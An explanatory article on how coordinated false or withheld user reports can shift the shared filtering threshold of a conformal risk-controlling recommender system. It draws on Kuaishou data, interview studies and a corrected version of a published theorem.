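# Robustness of recommender systems to coordinated false reporting by users

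## How user reports set a recommender's filter

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (videos, songs, posts, products) to show a person, usually from a catalogue far too large to browse. The feeds of YouTube and TikTok are recommender systems, and so is the list of suggested songs in a music app. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that nearly half of the world's population uses one every day. These systems rely mostly on what people watch, how long they watch it, and what they like and share. Many also use what people say they do not want, through buttons such as "Not Interested" or "Do not recommend".

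Most people who tap a report button expect to see less similar content in their own feed. In some designs, though, the platform pools everyone's reports to decide what to filter from every feed, so a group that reports dishonestly can change what strangers see. How much depends on the mechanism, and researchers have directly measured the weakness in only one, the risk-controlling recommender that De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) proposed in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*. An overlapping team then attacked it in simulation in the 2026 study.

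### Two kinds of report

Platforms usually offer two separate ways to object to an item. Users give negative feedback by tapping "Not Interested" or a similar button to indicate that they do not want the item. They file a violation report to complain that an item or an account breaks the platform's rules or the law, which can lead to removal. A moderator can check a violation report by looking at the item, but nobody else can check negative feedback because it concerns the user's own taste.

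In their 2026 study, De Toni and colleagues use "report" to mean a tap on "Not Interested", which they distinguish from flagging a breach of the rules. The data separate the two a little less clearly. Both studies use records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and the 2025 paper describes the negative signal in those records as clicks on "Do not recommend" or "Report".

A false report is negative feedback or a violation report that misstates the sender's reaction or the item's status, sent to change what other people see. A coordinated group is a set of accounts that share a target and a way of reporting. The accounts may belong to volunteers, paid workers, or a single person.

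Coordinated reports are not always false. If a thousand people who have watched a video and sincerely dislike it agree in a group chat to tap "Not Interested", their reports are still honest, because each tap reflects a real reaction. If they instead accuse the video of a fraud that they know it does not contain, those violation reports are false, even though the dislike is real. If half of them did not dislike the video and tapped "Not Interested" out of loyalty, the platform receives 500 honest reports and 500 false ones, which look identical in its logs.

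Honest mass reporting is difficult for any defence to handle, because a filter that relies on reports alone responds to a thousand honest users just as it would to a thousand dishonest ones. De Toni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar problem with small groups, where a few people who report often and in good faith may push the whole system towards stricter filtering, much as attackers do.

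### Filter first, then rank

The risk-controlling recommender works with two scores. A model known as the ranker estimates how relevant an item is to a given user, for example how much of a video that user would watch. Another model produces a risk score, r, between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely that user is to report that item. A cut-off called the threshold, written λ (lambda), settles which risk scores are too high. Item i stays available to user u only if

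1 − r(i, u) ≥ λ.

With λ at 0.7, an item survives if its risk score is 0.3 or lower. A higher λ filters more.

Large recommenders commonly run in stages. *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a retrieval phase gathers candidates and a ranking phase orders them. De Toni and colleagues make the filter their first stage. It drops every item that fails the test above, regardless of the item's relevance score. The ranker then orders the remaining items, and the user sees the top k, with k set to 20 in the experiments.

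In this design, a platform must use past reports to set λ and may also train the risk model on them. In 2025, De Toni and colleagues compared four risk models, two of which used negative feedback. The best model, LightGCL, did not use it, which they attributed to how rarely people on Kuaishou report anything. Reports therefore affect the filter mainly through λ, so an attacker would target how λ is set.

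The platform sets λ to keep the average risk of its recommendation lists at or below a risk limit, α (alpha). A list's risk is the share of its items that the user reports as unwanted, so one report in a list of 20 gives a risk of 0.05.

### Short lists and repeated items

The simplest way to lower risk is to delete items, but this shortens lists. In a four-item example from De Toni and colleagues, the ranker gives item D a score of 5 and items A, B and C a score of 1 each. The platform filters on that same score, and D is the item the user would report. Removing D requires a threshold above 5, which also removes A, B and C and leaves the user with an empty list. This case is extreme, but any threshold removes everything on the wrong side of it, and since no score sorts items perfectly, that will include some wanted items.

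The proposed remedy is to refill the list with repeated safe items, which are items the user has already watched for longer than some minimum time and did not report. The system adds these to the pool that survived the filter, and the ranker picks the top k from the combined pool. As written, this procedure lets an old video displace a new one that passed the filter. In the experiments, the old videos kept their original watch time as their ranking score.

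This approach relies on users not reporting a repeated video if they didn't report it the first time. The Kuaishou records mostly support this assumption: 99.79% of repeated videos drew no report on either showing, and 0.11% drew a report only on the second. But that 0.11% was enough to push average risk over the limit when De Toni and colleagues refilled lists with no minimum watch time. At least three quarters of the videos reported only on the second showing had no watch time on the first, which suggests that users had skipped them without forming a view. Requiring that the user had watched at least some of the video brought risk back under the limit. Stricter minimums also worked but left fewer videos to refill with. A new user, who has no viewing history, may get a short list whatever the minimum.

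A feed full of repeats would feel odder on a video app than on a music service. Only 2.6% of the videos people watched on Kuaishou were ones they had seen before, but repetition is the norm in music. Tran and colleagues found that repeats made up 72% of the songs their model had to predict on Last.fm and 89% on Deezer, according to *What Survives the Stress Test?* (2026), a digest of journal articles. People also tap "Not Interested" when they are bored with a repetitive feed. De Toni and colleagues (2026) point out that this could start a loop in which the taps tighten the filter and the tighter filter brings more repeats, though they did not test for it.

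### The rule for the threshold

To choose λ, the platform sets aside some records of users' past reports and uses them for nothing else. This is the calibration set. Suppose it covers Q users. For any candidate λ, the platform can work out which list each of these users would have received and what share of it they reported. The average of those shares is the empirical risk, R̂(λ). The platform then sets

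λ̂ = inf { λ : (Q/(Q+1)) · R̂(λ) + 1/(Q+1) ≤ α },

where "inf" can be read as "the lowest λ that passes the test". The rule comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control*. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. It works on top of any model, good or bad, which is much of its appeal.

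Q · R̂(λ) is the sum of the Q calibration users' risks. To test a threshold λ, the platform adds 1 to this sum, divides by Q + 1, and checks that the result is at most α. The added 1 is the risk for the next user, whom the platform has not yet seen, in the worst case where that user reports every item in the list. If no threshold passes, the platform uses the strictest one available. This always happens when α is below 1/(Q + 1), because the added 1 is then enough to push the result above α. An α of 5% therefore requires at least 19 calibration users.

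Here is an invented case with five users, each with a list of four items.

| User | Risk scores of the four items |
|---|---|
| A | 0.9 (reported), 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 (reported), 0.3 (reported), 0.1, 0.1 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| D | 0.7 (reported), 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |
| E | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 |

The risk limit is 0.25, which is above 1/6, so the platform may be able to meet it. The candidate thresholds are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A repeated safe item fills every filtered slot, so each list keeps four items.

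| Threshold λ | Slots filtered, of 20 | Sum of the five risks | (Sum + 1) / 6 | At or below 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.292 | No |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.208 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0.167 | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.2, the filter removes only A's worst item. B still has two reported items out of four, for a risk of 0.5, and D has one, for a risk of 0.25. At 0.5, the only reported item left is one that the risk model scored at 0.3 for B. Two thresholds pass, and the platform uses the lower one, 0.5.

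User C reported nothing but still loses the item scored 0.6 because of B's and D's reports. If user E, who was content with everything, also reports the two items scored 0.1, the threshold of 0.5 fails at 0.292 and the threshold of 0.8 passes at exactly 0.25. Repeats then fill ten of the twenty slots instead of four. One person's two reports cause this change, but each user has far more influence in this five-user example than on a real platform.

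None of this requires retraining a model. The platform can compute λ̂ once for each value of α, store it, and update it as new reports arrive. In the 2025 design, users can pick their own α, but everyone who picks the same α gets the same threshold, which the platform computes from all users' reports.

### What the guarantee covers

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected risk of the next user's list is at most α if a stricter threshold never raises any user's risk and the next user is equally likely to be any of the Q + 1 users, meaning the Q whose records the platform has and the next user. Suppose the platform also had the next user's records and chose the lowest threshold at which the average risk of all Q + 1 users met the limit. The next user's expected risk under that threshold would be the average over the Q + 1 users, which is at most α. The real rule assumes the worst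 case for the next user, so its threshold is always at least as strict, and the next user's expected risk is no higher.

The final step requires users to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Someone who received the Q + 1 records in random order could then do no better than chance at guessing which one belonged to the new user. Drawing all the users at random from the same population meets this requirement. It is not met if the platform calibrates on adults and then serves teenagers, or calibrates in April for an audience whose tastes have changed by December. The models must also stay fixed during calibration. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the exchangeability assumption for a trained model that is fixed in this way.

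The preceding step requires that risk never rise as λ rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the rule can miss its limit by an arbitrary amount. Removing items can increase risk if the list shrinks, although De Toni and colleagues argue that it cannot and that their system therefore meets the condition. For example, a list of four items with one report has a risk of 1/4, and deleting one of the other three raises the risk to 1/3. Refilling each empty slot with an item that the user will not report avoids this problem, because the list stays the same length and the number of reported items cannot rise.

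De Toni and colleagues mention a general repair in a footnote, though for a different reason (the order of items in a list). For each user and each λ, the platform substitutes the highest risk found at that threshold or any stricter one. The substituted figure cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the theorem applies again, but the filter becomes more cautious. Recent theory offers alternatives. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof really depends on stability, roughly the property that leaving out one record changes the result very little. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gets a guarantee without the monotonicity condition, provided the calibration set is large compared with the number of thresholds tried.

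Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is only for an average over users and over the random choice of which users are in the calibration set, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. In one of the original experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a model that outlines gut polyps in medical images to miss no more than 10% of the polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

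On ordinary Kuaishou records, the average reduction in unwanted items in the test data met or exceeded the target across ten runs and all four risk models, as long as refilled videos met the minimum watch time. The reduction varied between users, however. At the milder settings, users who seldom report got a larger reduction than the target, which De Toni and colleagues take as a sign that frequent reporters have an outsized influence on the shared threshold.

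The guarantee limits how often users report items, which matches how often they dislike them only if everyone reports honestly and consistently. A user who scrolls past a video in disgust without reporting it counts as satisfied. False reports of videos a user enjoyed count as dislikes and use up part of a limit that all users share.

### How researchers score the result

A filter can stay within its risk limit and still make people's feeds worse, so the studies also score the quality of the filtered recommendations. Two of the scores are standard in the field. nDCG@20 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) measures how close to the top a 20-item list places relevant items, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each relevant item adds 1/log₂(position + 1) to a total, which is divided by the highest total possible. If a user has only one relevant item, the score is 1 when that item comes first and 1/log₂(4),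 or 0.5, when it comes third. Recall@20 is the share of the user's relevant items that appear in the list, regardless of order. If the list includes four of a user's ten relevant videos, recall is 0.4.

Novelty is the share of the list that the user has not seen before, so a list of 20 videos with five repeats has a novelty of 0.75. Repeating safe videos therefore lowers novelty, and it also lowers recall when a repeat replaces a new video the user would have liked.

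Exposure is the chance that an item from a given group appears in a user's top recommendations, and it matters most to the people who made the items. Suppose a platform has 50 cooking videos and 100 users, which makes 5,000 possible pairings of a video with a user. If cooking videos fill 250 places in those users' top-20 lists, their exposure is 5%. Users who coordinate to bury a topic try to lower its exposure among other users.

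### Still a research proposal

The 2025 paper won the best paper award at RecSys, the main academic conference on recommender systems. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2025), a European Commission body where one of the authors was a visiting scientist, announced the prize in *ECAT scientists win Best Paper Award at RecSys 2025 in Prague*. The Centre described the method as research tested on a platform's dataset and mentioned no platform that uses it. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2023) presented an earlier form of the idea, a method that guarantees that a recommended set contains mostly good items.

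In 2026, ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems accepted an extended version, "Towards Mitigating Unwanted Recommendations with Risk-Controlling Recommender Systems". *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations* (2026), a summary of newly accepted articles, reports that the extended version adds a music-streaming dataset, Yambda-500m, to the Kuaishou records. The added dataset is useful because the 2025 results came from a single app, and disliking a song differs from tapping "Not Interested" on a video.

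No platform is known to run the report-based system, so the evidence on how well it withstands a coordinated group comes from proofs and from simulations on recorded data. De Toni and colleagues call their 2026 attack study a "pre-deployment audit". The closest example of live use involves a different filter. *CoCo* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a conformal method for suppressing search results on live Amazon traffic and measured gains in revenue and profit. That filter relies on predictions of how much showing a result would help, not on user reports.

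## How people report when nobody coordinates them

The shared threshold depends on an average of users' reports, so when most people report almost nothing, someone who reports a lot has as much influence on it as many other users combined. A coordinated group therefore has more influence when everyone else reports less, and Kuaishou users report very rarely.

### Reports on Kuaishou

The Kuaishou records in both studies by De Toni and colleagues come from KuaiRand, a public dataset. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) logged 12 kinds of feedback for it and, for two weeks, inserted randomly chosen videos into people's feeds without telling them. Some of the reports may therefore be about videos that no ranker would have picked, and people might report those more readily. In 2025, De Toni and colleagues knew of no other public dataset with realistic negative feedback from individual users. The Mozilla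 Foundation's YouTube Regrets data include similar feedback, but only in aggregate.

According to the 2025 paper, 27,000 users watched about 32 million videos between 8 April and 8 May 2022. The 32 million must be a count of different videos, because 7,601 of those users alone had 56 million interactions. These 7,601 users each reported at least one video. About 29% of the sample did so, and further filtering reduced the number slightly. The 7,601 users watched an average of 7,417 videos each, or roughly 240 a day, which adds up to about 56 million. The experiments use a smaller set of 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, because they keep only videos that at least one person watched twice.

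The other 71% of users reported nothing all month. Among those who did report, most did so very rarely.

| Share of watched videos that the user reported | Users | Share of the 7,601 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 4,569 | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 1,909 | 25.1% |
| 0.3% to 1% | 827 | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 296 | 3.9% |

Among users who reported videos, 60% reported fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the videos they watched, and 96% reported fewer than 1 in 100. The median user watched 4,623 videos. Someone in the 60% group who watched that many reported at most four of them in a month.

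A footnote in the 2026 attack study cites the 2025 paper for a far lower average of about 0.002% per user, which is inconsistent with the table. If every user in the table reported at the bottom of their range (0% in the first row, 0.1% in the second, and so on), the average would still be 0.097%, almost fifty times the footnote's figure. Including the 71% of users who reported nothing lowers this minimum only to about 0.03%.

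The most likely explanation is a stray percent sign. In an appendix to the same study, De Toni and colleagues give the chance that a user reports a video as a fraction, about 0.002, which is 0.2%. That figure covers only two groups of videos, but it is close to the table's average, which is 0.21% if we use the midpoint of each of the first three ranges and guess 1.5% for the last.

The correction affects how realistic the simulated attacks are. The least active attackers in the simulations report 0.1% of the videos they see, which De Toni and colleagues describe as close to real behaviour. That description is fair if the average reporter reports about 0.2% of videos, but if the true average were 0.002%, those attackers would be fifty times as active as the average reporter.

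### Heavy reporters and the shared threshold

Every calibration user counts equally in the average, but someone who reports nothing adds nothing to the sum. The 40% of people who reported at least 1 video in 1,000 account for at least 62% of the sum of all 7,601 people's reporting rates. The exact share would differ on the 20-item lists that the platform uses for calibration, but heavy reporters would still supply much of the risk that the threshold has to reduce.

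De Toni and colleagues split users into two groups at a reporting rate of 0.1%. At mild settings, unwanted videos fell by more than the target for the group that reported less, so these users could have had the promised reduction with fewer videos removed or replaced. Ranking quality, measured by nDCG, was about the same for both groups.

The records contain no evidence that these heavy reporters acted in bad faith, and their reports probably tighten the filter less than the same number of reports from attackers would. Honest users report videos they dislike, and a good risk model will have given many of those high risk scores, so even a mild filter removes them. Attackers can choose to report videos with low risk scores, which only a strict filter removes.

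If the average reporter objects to 0.2% of videos, a person who reports 10% of what they see adds about as much to the sum as fifty average reporters. If the calibration set also includes the 71% of people who never report, that person adds as much as roughly 170 average users. The experiments appear to include only people who reported something, so a small group could have more relative weight on a real platform than in the simulations.

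### Silence is a poor sign of approval

People may dislike more videos than they report, so a low reporting rate doesn't necessarily mean that they like most of what they see. In records of repeated videos, about 60% of the videos that people reported on the second showing were ones they had watched or skipped without reporting on the first. Some people may just have skipped the video the first time, but De Toni and colleagues suggest that others found reporting too much trouble because it takes several taps.

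People were more consistent about videos they had already reported. Kuaishou showed about 8% of the 7,601 users at least one such video again, and those users reported these videos again roughly 70% of the time.

On Kuaishou, people watched reported and unreported videos for similar shares of their length. In both cases, many viewings lasted almost no time, and many others ran to about the full length of the video. Overall, 21% of interactions had no watch time. A platform therefore could not treat a long viewing as proof that a report was insincere, because honest users also report videos after watching them to the end.

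Interviews help explain why people stay silent. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports interviews of about an hour each with 15 people about their experience of the "Not Interested" button. Thirteen found the options too vague, twelve disliked not knowing whether the platform had processed their feedback, and eleven worried that content they wanted to hide for a while would disappear for good. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), most interviewees said they did nothing about their recommendations, which one described as being "kind of lazy about stuff like that".

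### Why people press "Not Interested"

The closest look at users' motives comes from a master's thesis at KAIST, a South Korean university. For *Why Social Media Users Press "Not Interested"*, Hong (2025) interviewed 28 Instagram users, recruited through Korean university communities and social media, who had pressed the button more than 12 times in the previous year. Instagram keeps a history of these taps, so participants could review real examples rather than rely on memory alone.

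Many of the taps had little to do with the quality of the post. Some participants wanted to avoid sexism or sexual content, but others feared that a friend might glance at their screen and get the wrong idea about them. One removed advice about a scholarship after two rejections. Another was tired of dance challenges but had nothing against dancing. A third kept pressing the button on posts about ISTP, a Myers-Briggs personality type, because an ex-girlfriend had that type. People also hid videos they enjoyed too much and later regretted watching.

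Participants generally hoped that tapping "Not Interested" would change only their own feed. They saw this as an advantage over "Dislike" or "Report", which might hurt the person who made the post. Some used "Not Interested" in the hope of a wider effect when no other button suited them. But a platform that pooled these taps to filter everyone's feed would be using them in a way most participants did not intend.

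The interviewees used the button unusually often, and 28 interviews cannot show how common each motive is. People also have reasons not to tell a researcher that they pressed a button out of spite or as part of a campaign. The interviewees could not know what Instagram did with their taps, and many said they were unsure.

Users do seem to distinguish between the two kinds of report. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people steer their recommendations, marking a post as "Not interested" was the most common form of explicit feedback, mentioned by 21 participants. Participants reserved blocking and reporting for content that provoked a strong reaction, such as offensive posts.

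### What the button does to a feed

Researchers cannot tell from interviews whether the button works, so some have tested it with accounts they control. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did this on TikTok's mobile app. They first built a history of interest in a topic on one account by searching for the topic and watching every video on it among 200 recommendations. They then copied that account's viewing history to several new accounts and used each one to react differently to the next 200 videos.

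In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The researchers then ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Marking videos "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen runs, and they found no significant difference in the other five.

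The effect did not always last. In a final stage, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching the topic. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It returned less often for accounts that had used the button. Northeastern Global News (2026) reported in *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes after a person stops objecting. The experiment did not test stopping alone, because the accounts had also started watching the topic again, which would be grounds for any recommender to bring it back.

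De Toni and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Liu, Wu and Resnick, report that few YouTube users know about the button, that it is awkward to use and that it has limited effect. The TikTok results are more encouraging, at least for people who find the button, which TikTok places behind a long press or in the "Share" menu. However, Kaplan and colleagues measured only the feed of the account that pressed the button. Their experiment does not show whether those taps changed anyone else's recommendations, which is the effect that a coordinated group would want.

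### Who files violation reports

Researchers know more about the people who file violation reports. *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint, Theocharis and colleagues, 2026) compared 699 people who had reported potentially illegal posts to REspect!, a German organisation that forwards such material to the police, with 1,353 people from an online panel, chosen to resemble the German population. The paper cites earlier German research which found that 34% of the population had reported something to a platform, but only around 5% had gone to an outside organisation.

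The people who reported to REspect! were well to the left of the general population and much more active in politics. In the previous year, 84% had signed a petition and half had attended a protest. When asked why they report content in general, 35% said it was their civic duty and 19% said they were advocating for a cause. Only 18% of the reported posts were personal attacks on the person reporting, while 39% targeted groups to which that person did not belong. Most people had used REspect! once, and a small number of frequent reporters sent a disproportionate share of the reports. These frequent reporters were also more politically uniform.

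People who share political views and see similar posts may well report the same ones without ever communicating. Software that looks for accounts with matching reports could wrongly flag them as a coordinated group.

The survey probably overstates how public-spirited reporters are. Only 5% to 11% of eligible people took part in a given month, and those with a strong sense of civic duty were presumably the most likely to. The survey came under attack after public announcements about REspect!'s official status, and the researchers removed 156 inauthentic responses. They could not rule out that some remaining respondents had reported strategically.

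Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged a post, most of them from marginalised groups. They flagged posts because they expected others to do the same, which would keep online spaces clean for everybody. Their understanding of how platforms evaluate flags had large gaps because the platforms disclose so little. The paper also cites earlier research on gaming platforms, where players flagged teammates they blamed for losing a match, which likewise needed no coordination.

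### Telling an honest report from a false one

Negative feedback concerns the user's own taste, so the content of a post is little help in judging whether the feedback is honest. Someone who carefully read the posts about ISTP still could not tell that the taps on them were honest.

A moderator can check whether a violation report is correct, but that still leaves the sender's motive open. Etienne and Çelebi (2023), in *Listen to What They Say*, examined 8,975 posts that people in France, the UK and the US had reported as false news on Facebook and Instagram in June 2020. Both authors worked for Meta, which owns the two platforms. Fact-checkers had confirmed only 7% of the posts as false news, but it would be a mistake to treat the other 93% of reports as dishonest. The authors sorted them by what the post contained:

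| What the post contained | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| False news confirmed by fact-checkers | 7% |
| Another claim that someone could reasonably dispute | 35% |
| Spam or another problem, reported in the wrong category | 20% |
| Unclear cases | 3% |
| Probably nothing relevant to moderators | 34% |

The last group included opinions, photos of couples and selfies at the gym. Etienne and Çelebi suspect that people reported many of these to annoy whoever posted them. If so, false violation reports are common even without a campaign, and a small campaign would be hard to spot among them. The 34% is only a rough guide to bad faith. Etienne and Çelebi gave reporters the benefit of the doubt whenever a post contained a disputable claim, and they accept that nobody can know whether a reporter believed the claim was false or merely disliked it. They also chose their sample to include as many different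 posts and reporters as possible, which would tend to leave out mass campaigns.

Report volume is also an unreliable sign of abuse. Etienne and Çelebi found 43 Instagram users who had each filed more than 1,000 reports in 90 days. One of them had sent 1,175 reports about just 37 posts, repetition that a platform might expect from an attacker. Ten of those posts were in the sample, and fact-checkers had confirmed eight as misinformation.

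## Theory: how false reports use up a shared risk limit

The platform adds up everyone's reports and tightens the filter until the total is within the risk limit, so any false reports that remain leave less room for honest ones. De Toni and colleagues (2026) formalized this as a theorem. Most of the proof is simple algebra, but its last step contains a mistake. Correcting it hardly changes the result for a small group that reports a lot, but it shows that a group can loosen the filter by reporting nothing.

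### Splitting the average

Suppose the calibration set covers Q users, and K of them are colluders, meaning members of a coordinated group. The other Q − K are ordinary users who report honestly. At a given threshold λ, the colluders report an average share r of their lists. Write T(λ) for the sum of the ordinary users' risks. The average risk across the calibration set is then

R̂(λ) = (T(λ) + K·r) / Q.

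The platform accepts a threshold if (Q/(Q+1)) · R̂(λ) + 1/(Q+1) is at most α. Substituting the split average cancels Q and gives

T(λ)/(Q+1) + K·r/(Q+1) + 1/(Q+1) ≤ α.

Moving the colluders' term to the other side gives

(T(λ) + 1)/(Q+1) ≤ α − K·r/(Q+1).

The left side is what the platform would have calculated if the colluders had reported nothing. Their reports therefore have the same effect on the threshold as lowering the risk limit by K·r/(Q+1). De Toni and colleagues describe this as consuming part of a risk budget. Their proof gives every colluder the same r, but only the total matters, so r can also be an average across colluders.

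Theorem 1 extends this to an ordinary user whom the platform has not yet seen:

expected risk of an ordinary user ≤ max{0, α − K·r/(Q+1)}.

Corollary 2 covers the extreme case in which colluders report every item in their lists (r = 1). The bound then becomes max{0, α − K/(Q+1)}. Both formulas take the maximum with 0 because a share of reported items cannot be negative.

### Forty colluders among 4,000 users

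As an example, suppose a calibration set of 4,000 users includes 40 colluders, about the size of the larger groups in the simulations. Without a filter, ordinary users report 0.2% of the items in their lists. The platform promises to cut this rate by a quarter, so α is 0.15%. Each colluder reports two items in a list of 20, so r is 10%.

The colluders use up 40 × 0.1/4,001, or just under 0.1 percentage points, of the limit. By Theorem 1, the ceiling for everyone else falls from 0.15% to about 0.05%. Meeting the lower ceiling takes a 75% cut in unwanted items, although nobody asked for more than 25%.

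Counting individual reports makes this easier to follow. One report in a list of 20 adds 0.05 to the sum of risks, so the platform's calculation looks like this:

| Use of the limit | Reports |
|---|---|
| Total that the limit allows | 120 |
| Reserved for the next user, who might report all 20 items | 20 |
| Sent by the 40 colluders | 80 |
| Left for the 3,960 ordinary users | 20 |

With no filter, those 3,960 users would send about 158 reports, so the platform must find a threshold that cuts this by 87%, to 20. The cut is more than 75% because of the reserve, the 1/(Q+1) term in the formula, which is 0.025 percentage points here. Even without colluders, the reserve would leave only 100 reports for 4,000 honest users who would otherwise send 160, so the platform would have to cut reports by 37.5% to promise a 25% cut. The reserve matters less in a larger calibration set, because with 400,000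 users it would still be 20 reports, but out of 12,000.

A lower ceiling does not by itself prove that ordinary users see fewer unwanted items, since their risk might already have been well below the old one. Angelopoulos and colleagues rule this out with a second theorem, which shows that the rule is never much stricter than necessary. If users are independent draws from one population and their risks do not tend to jump at the same thresholds, the expected risk is at least α − 2/(Q+1), which is 0.10% in the example. The attack therefore lowers ordinary users' risk from at least 0.10% to about 0.05% or less, provided the colluders keep r at 10%.

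If the colluders instead report everything, far fewer are needed. Five would send 100 reports, which is all that remains after the reserve. With six, no threshold passes while they keep r at 1, so the platform falls back on its strictest one.

Theorem 1 then gives ordinary users an expected risk of zero, but the underlying guarantee no longer supports this, because Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that every user's risk is at most α at the strictest threshold. That is false for someone who reports everything. Whether ordinary users see any unwanted items depends on how they react to the repeated items that now fill their lists. The colluders have no safe items to repeat, because they reported them all, so their lists shrink as the filter tightens. They still report everything left until the lists are empty.

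### The wrong denominator

The standard guarantee applies to a new user who is exchangeable with the users whose risks the platform has averaged. A new ordinary user is exchangeable with the Q − K ordinary users in the calibration set but not with the colluders. To bound the new user's risk, we therefore have to divide the ordinary users' total risk by Q − K + 1, the number of ordinary users plus the new user. De Toni and colleagues remove the colluders' reports from the total but still divide by Q + 1, which makes the average risk of ordinary users look lower than it is.

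The correction below is not in their paper, but it needs only one more line. Multiply the last inequality by Q + 1, divide it by Q − K + 1, and write b for K/(Q+1), which is almost exactly the group's share of the calibration set:

(T(λ) + 1)/(Q − K + 1) ≤ (α − b·r)/(1 − b).

The left side is now the standard test for a calibration set of Q − K ordinary users, so the right side is an upper bound on the next ordinary user's expected risk. Intuitively, the platform limits the average risk over all users, where colluders have weight b and ordinary users have weight 1 − b. If ordinary users have risk x, then b·r + (1 − b)·x can be at most α, and solving for x gives the same bound.

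The threshold depends on who is in the calibration set, and r changes with the threshold. The bound still holds if r is the colluders' expected risk at the threshold the platform actually uses. The proof follows that of the original guarantee, with the colluders' records held fixed. It uses the lowest threshold at which the risks of all Q + 1 people, including the next ordinary user, add up to at most α(Q + 1). This threshold is the same whichever ordinary user comes next, so that user's expected risk is the average for ordinary users, which is at most (α − b·r)/(1 − b). The platform's actual threshold is at least as strict, so neither that user's risk nor r can be higher there.

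In the example, the corrected ceiling is 0.0505% instead of 0.0500%, a difference too small for any platform to notice. For large groups, Theorem 1 can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the 4,000 calibration users never report anything and α is 10%. According to Theorem 1, the other half face a risk of at most 10%. But the rule allows the sum of risks to reach 399, and if all of that comes from the 2,000 users who do report, their average risk is almost 20%.

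*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) describes a similar problem in ordinary conformal prediction. When some of the calibration data comes from a different source, the guarantee holds for future cases drawn from the same contaminated mixture but may not hold for clean ones. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) studies one repair for poisoned calibration data, which is to remove suspicious records.

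Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more general bound for users who are not exchangeable, but it is too loose to help here. For each calibration user, the bound adds to α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much that user's distribution differs from the next user's. A single colluder who is completely unlike an ordinary user adds 1, which raises the bound above 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

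### Groups that report too little

The corrected ceiling is below α only when r is greater than α. A group tightens the guarantee for everyone else if its members report more than the limit allows on average, and loosens it if they report less. When the limit is as low as 0.15%, very few reports are enough to tighten the guarantee. The 40 colluders have 800 places in their lists, so one report among them makes r 0.125%, just under the limit, and two make it 0.25%.

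A group that reports nothing raises the ceiling to α/(1 − b). Someone might use many accounts that never report to keep spam in people's feeds.

| Silent group's share of calibration users | Ceiling for ordinary users when α is 0.15% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.152% |
| 10% | 0.167% |
| 25% | 0.200% |
| 50% | 0.300% |

This attack takes far more accounts than false reporting. Switching the filter off completely would take 1,500 silent accounts out of 4,000, because the remaining 2,500 people would then send only 100 reports even with no filter. With false reporting, 50 colluders who each report two items can use up all 100 reports, as long as the filter does not remove those items.

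Honest silence can also have this effect. If 71% of a platform's calibration users report nothing, as in the Kuaishou sample, the average risk over all users stays within the limit, but the ceiling rises to about 3.4 times α for those who do report, who are also the most likely to have wanted the filter.

### What happens as the filter tightens

False reports count only while the reported items remain in the colluders' lists. Once the threshold is high enough to filter out those items, safe items replace them, r falls, and the colluders use up less of the limit. How far a group can push the threshold therefore depends on the risk scores of the items it reports.

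Suppose the 40 colluders again report two items each. The platform tries four thresholds and accepts the lowest one with no more than 100 reports in total. The figures for ordinary users are invented.

| Threshold λ | Ordinary users only | With false reports on items scored 0.5 | With false reports on items scored 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 130 | 210 | 210 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 175 | 175 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 130 |
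| 0.8 | 18 | 18 | 98 |

Without an attack, the platform uses a threshold of 0.4. If the colluders file 80 false reports on items with a risk score of 0.5, the platform has to raise the threshold to 0.6, which removes those items and stops the reports from counting. If they file the same number on items scored 0.15, the reports still count at 0.8, and the platform has to raise the threshold that far.

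A group can raise the threshold only until its reported items are filtered out. After that, only honest reports remain, and the usual rule determines whether they fit within the risk limit. De Toni and colleagues conclude that an effective group must keep r high as the threshold rises, which means choosing items that the risk model scores as safe. Colluders cannot normally see risk scores, so they would have to guess which items those are.

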